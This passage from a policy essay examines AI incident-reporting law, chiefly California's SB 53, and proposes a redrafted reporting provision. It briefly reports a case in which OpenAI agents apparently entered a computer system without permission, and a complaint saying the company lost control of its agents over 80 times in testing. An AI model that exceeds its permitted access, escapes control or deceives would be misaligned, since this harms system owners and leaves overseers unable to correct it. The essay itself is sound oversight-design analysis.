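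The objection applies most directly to rules on the government's own use of AI. Some federal agencies have already avoided safeguards by deciding that a system is not high-impact, which is a mild example of officials learning where a boundary lies. Laws on developers fit the model less closely, because the danger there is that a company learns the boundary, and under SB 53 the company writes much of it.

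Peterson does not recommend abandoning written procedures, but distinguishes records that outsiders can inspect, which reduce abuse, from predictable approval criteria, which help insiders plan it. Reforms often increase both. A government can keep the records and limit the damage from predictable criteria by restricting how many versions of an action officials can submit, separating the reviewers from the people who carry out the action, and making appeals fast. Clearer rules may also shrink the grey area that a hostile government exploits, and Peterson accepts that the upturn in risk disappears if they shrink it fast enough.

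Vague rules have a similar weakness, because a hostile government can interpret them as it likes without experimenting. The model therefore supports adding safeguards to precise rules more strongly than it supports leaving rules vague.

### The cost of freezing a rule

A rule that is hard to change may also be hard to correct. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the dilemma that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Mistakes can also spread between states. New York and Illinois adopted the wording of California's incident definition, so all three states now share its gap.

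Legislators can write rules that gather evidence, then use it to improve the rules later. SB 53 takes this approach, and California's technology department must recommend updates every year. But the recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts, so they still depend on busy leaders following up. New York lets an agency update the details, which is quicker but also gives a hostile administration a faster way to weaken the rule.

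Legislators can limit that risk by writing the duty into the statute and leaving only the technical details to the agency. They can also have recommended updates take effect unless somebody rejects them.

### An incident report that needs fewer decisions

SB 53's incident provision is a good candidate for redrafting because officials must now settle difficult questions before they can receive basic information. Arnold and Llerena suggest that reporting start before harm occurs, cover unreleased models and include more detail. The version below adopts those ideas and adds automatic steps.

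1. A developer must notify the state within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one of its models entered a computer system without permission. The duty covers tests, unreleased models and incidents that harm nobody.
2. Within 30 days the developer must answer a fixed list of questions, including how the model got in, what instructions it had, which safeguards were off and when the developer noticed.
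3. A developer that misses either deadline must stop the kind of test or use involved until it files.
4. The state must publish a summary within 60 days of receiving the answers. If it does not, the developer must publish one, leaving out details that would help attackers.
5. Anyone whose system a model has entered may notify the state and the developer, which starts the 72 hours. That person may ask a court to order a missing report.
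6. The technology department must propose updates to the questions and to the trigger for reporting every year. They take effect after 90 days unless the emergency office rejects them and publishes its reasons.

Had this version applied in July, OpenAI would have had to notify the state within three days of hearing from Hugging Face and answer the questions by about mid-August. Bonta's complaint shows that he was still seeking basic details in November. Officials would not have had to decide whether the agents had deceived anyone or whether the risk of catastrophe had grown, and such questions would no longer wait for a leader's ruling.

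The redraft would bring in many more reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 of those incidents were reportable and an analyst spent two days on each, one company's reports would take about 160 working days, most of a year for one person. Many of the incidents would be trivial, which could make the serious ones harder to spot. The yearly update could narrow the criteria for reporting, but only if someone had read the reports.

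Developers might also monitor their models less closely to avoid having reason to believe anything. Victims' right to give notice reduces that incentive, but does not help if they never notice the intrusion. Courts might object to the last clause because it lets officials' proposals change a legal duty without a vote. Legislators could address this by restricting automatic updates to the list of questions.

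The attorney general would still have to decide whether to sue a developer that filed on time but gave thin or false answers.
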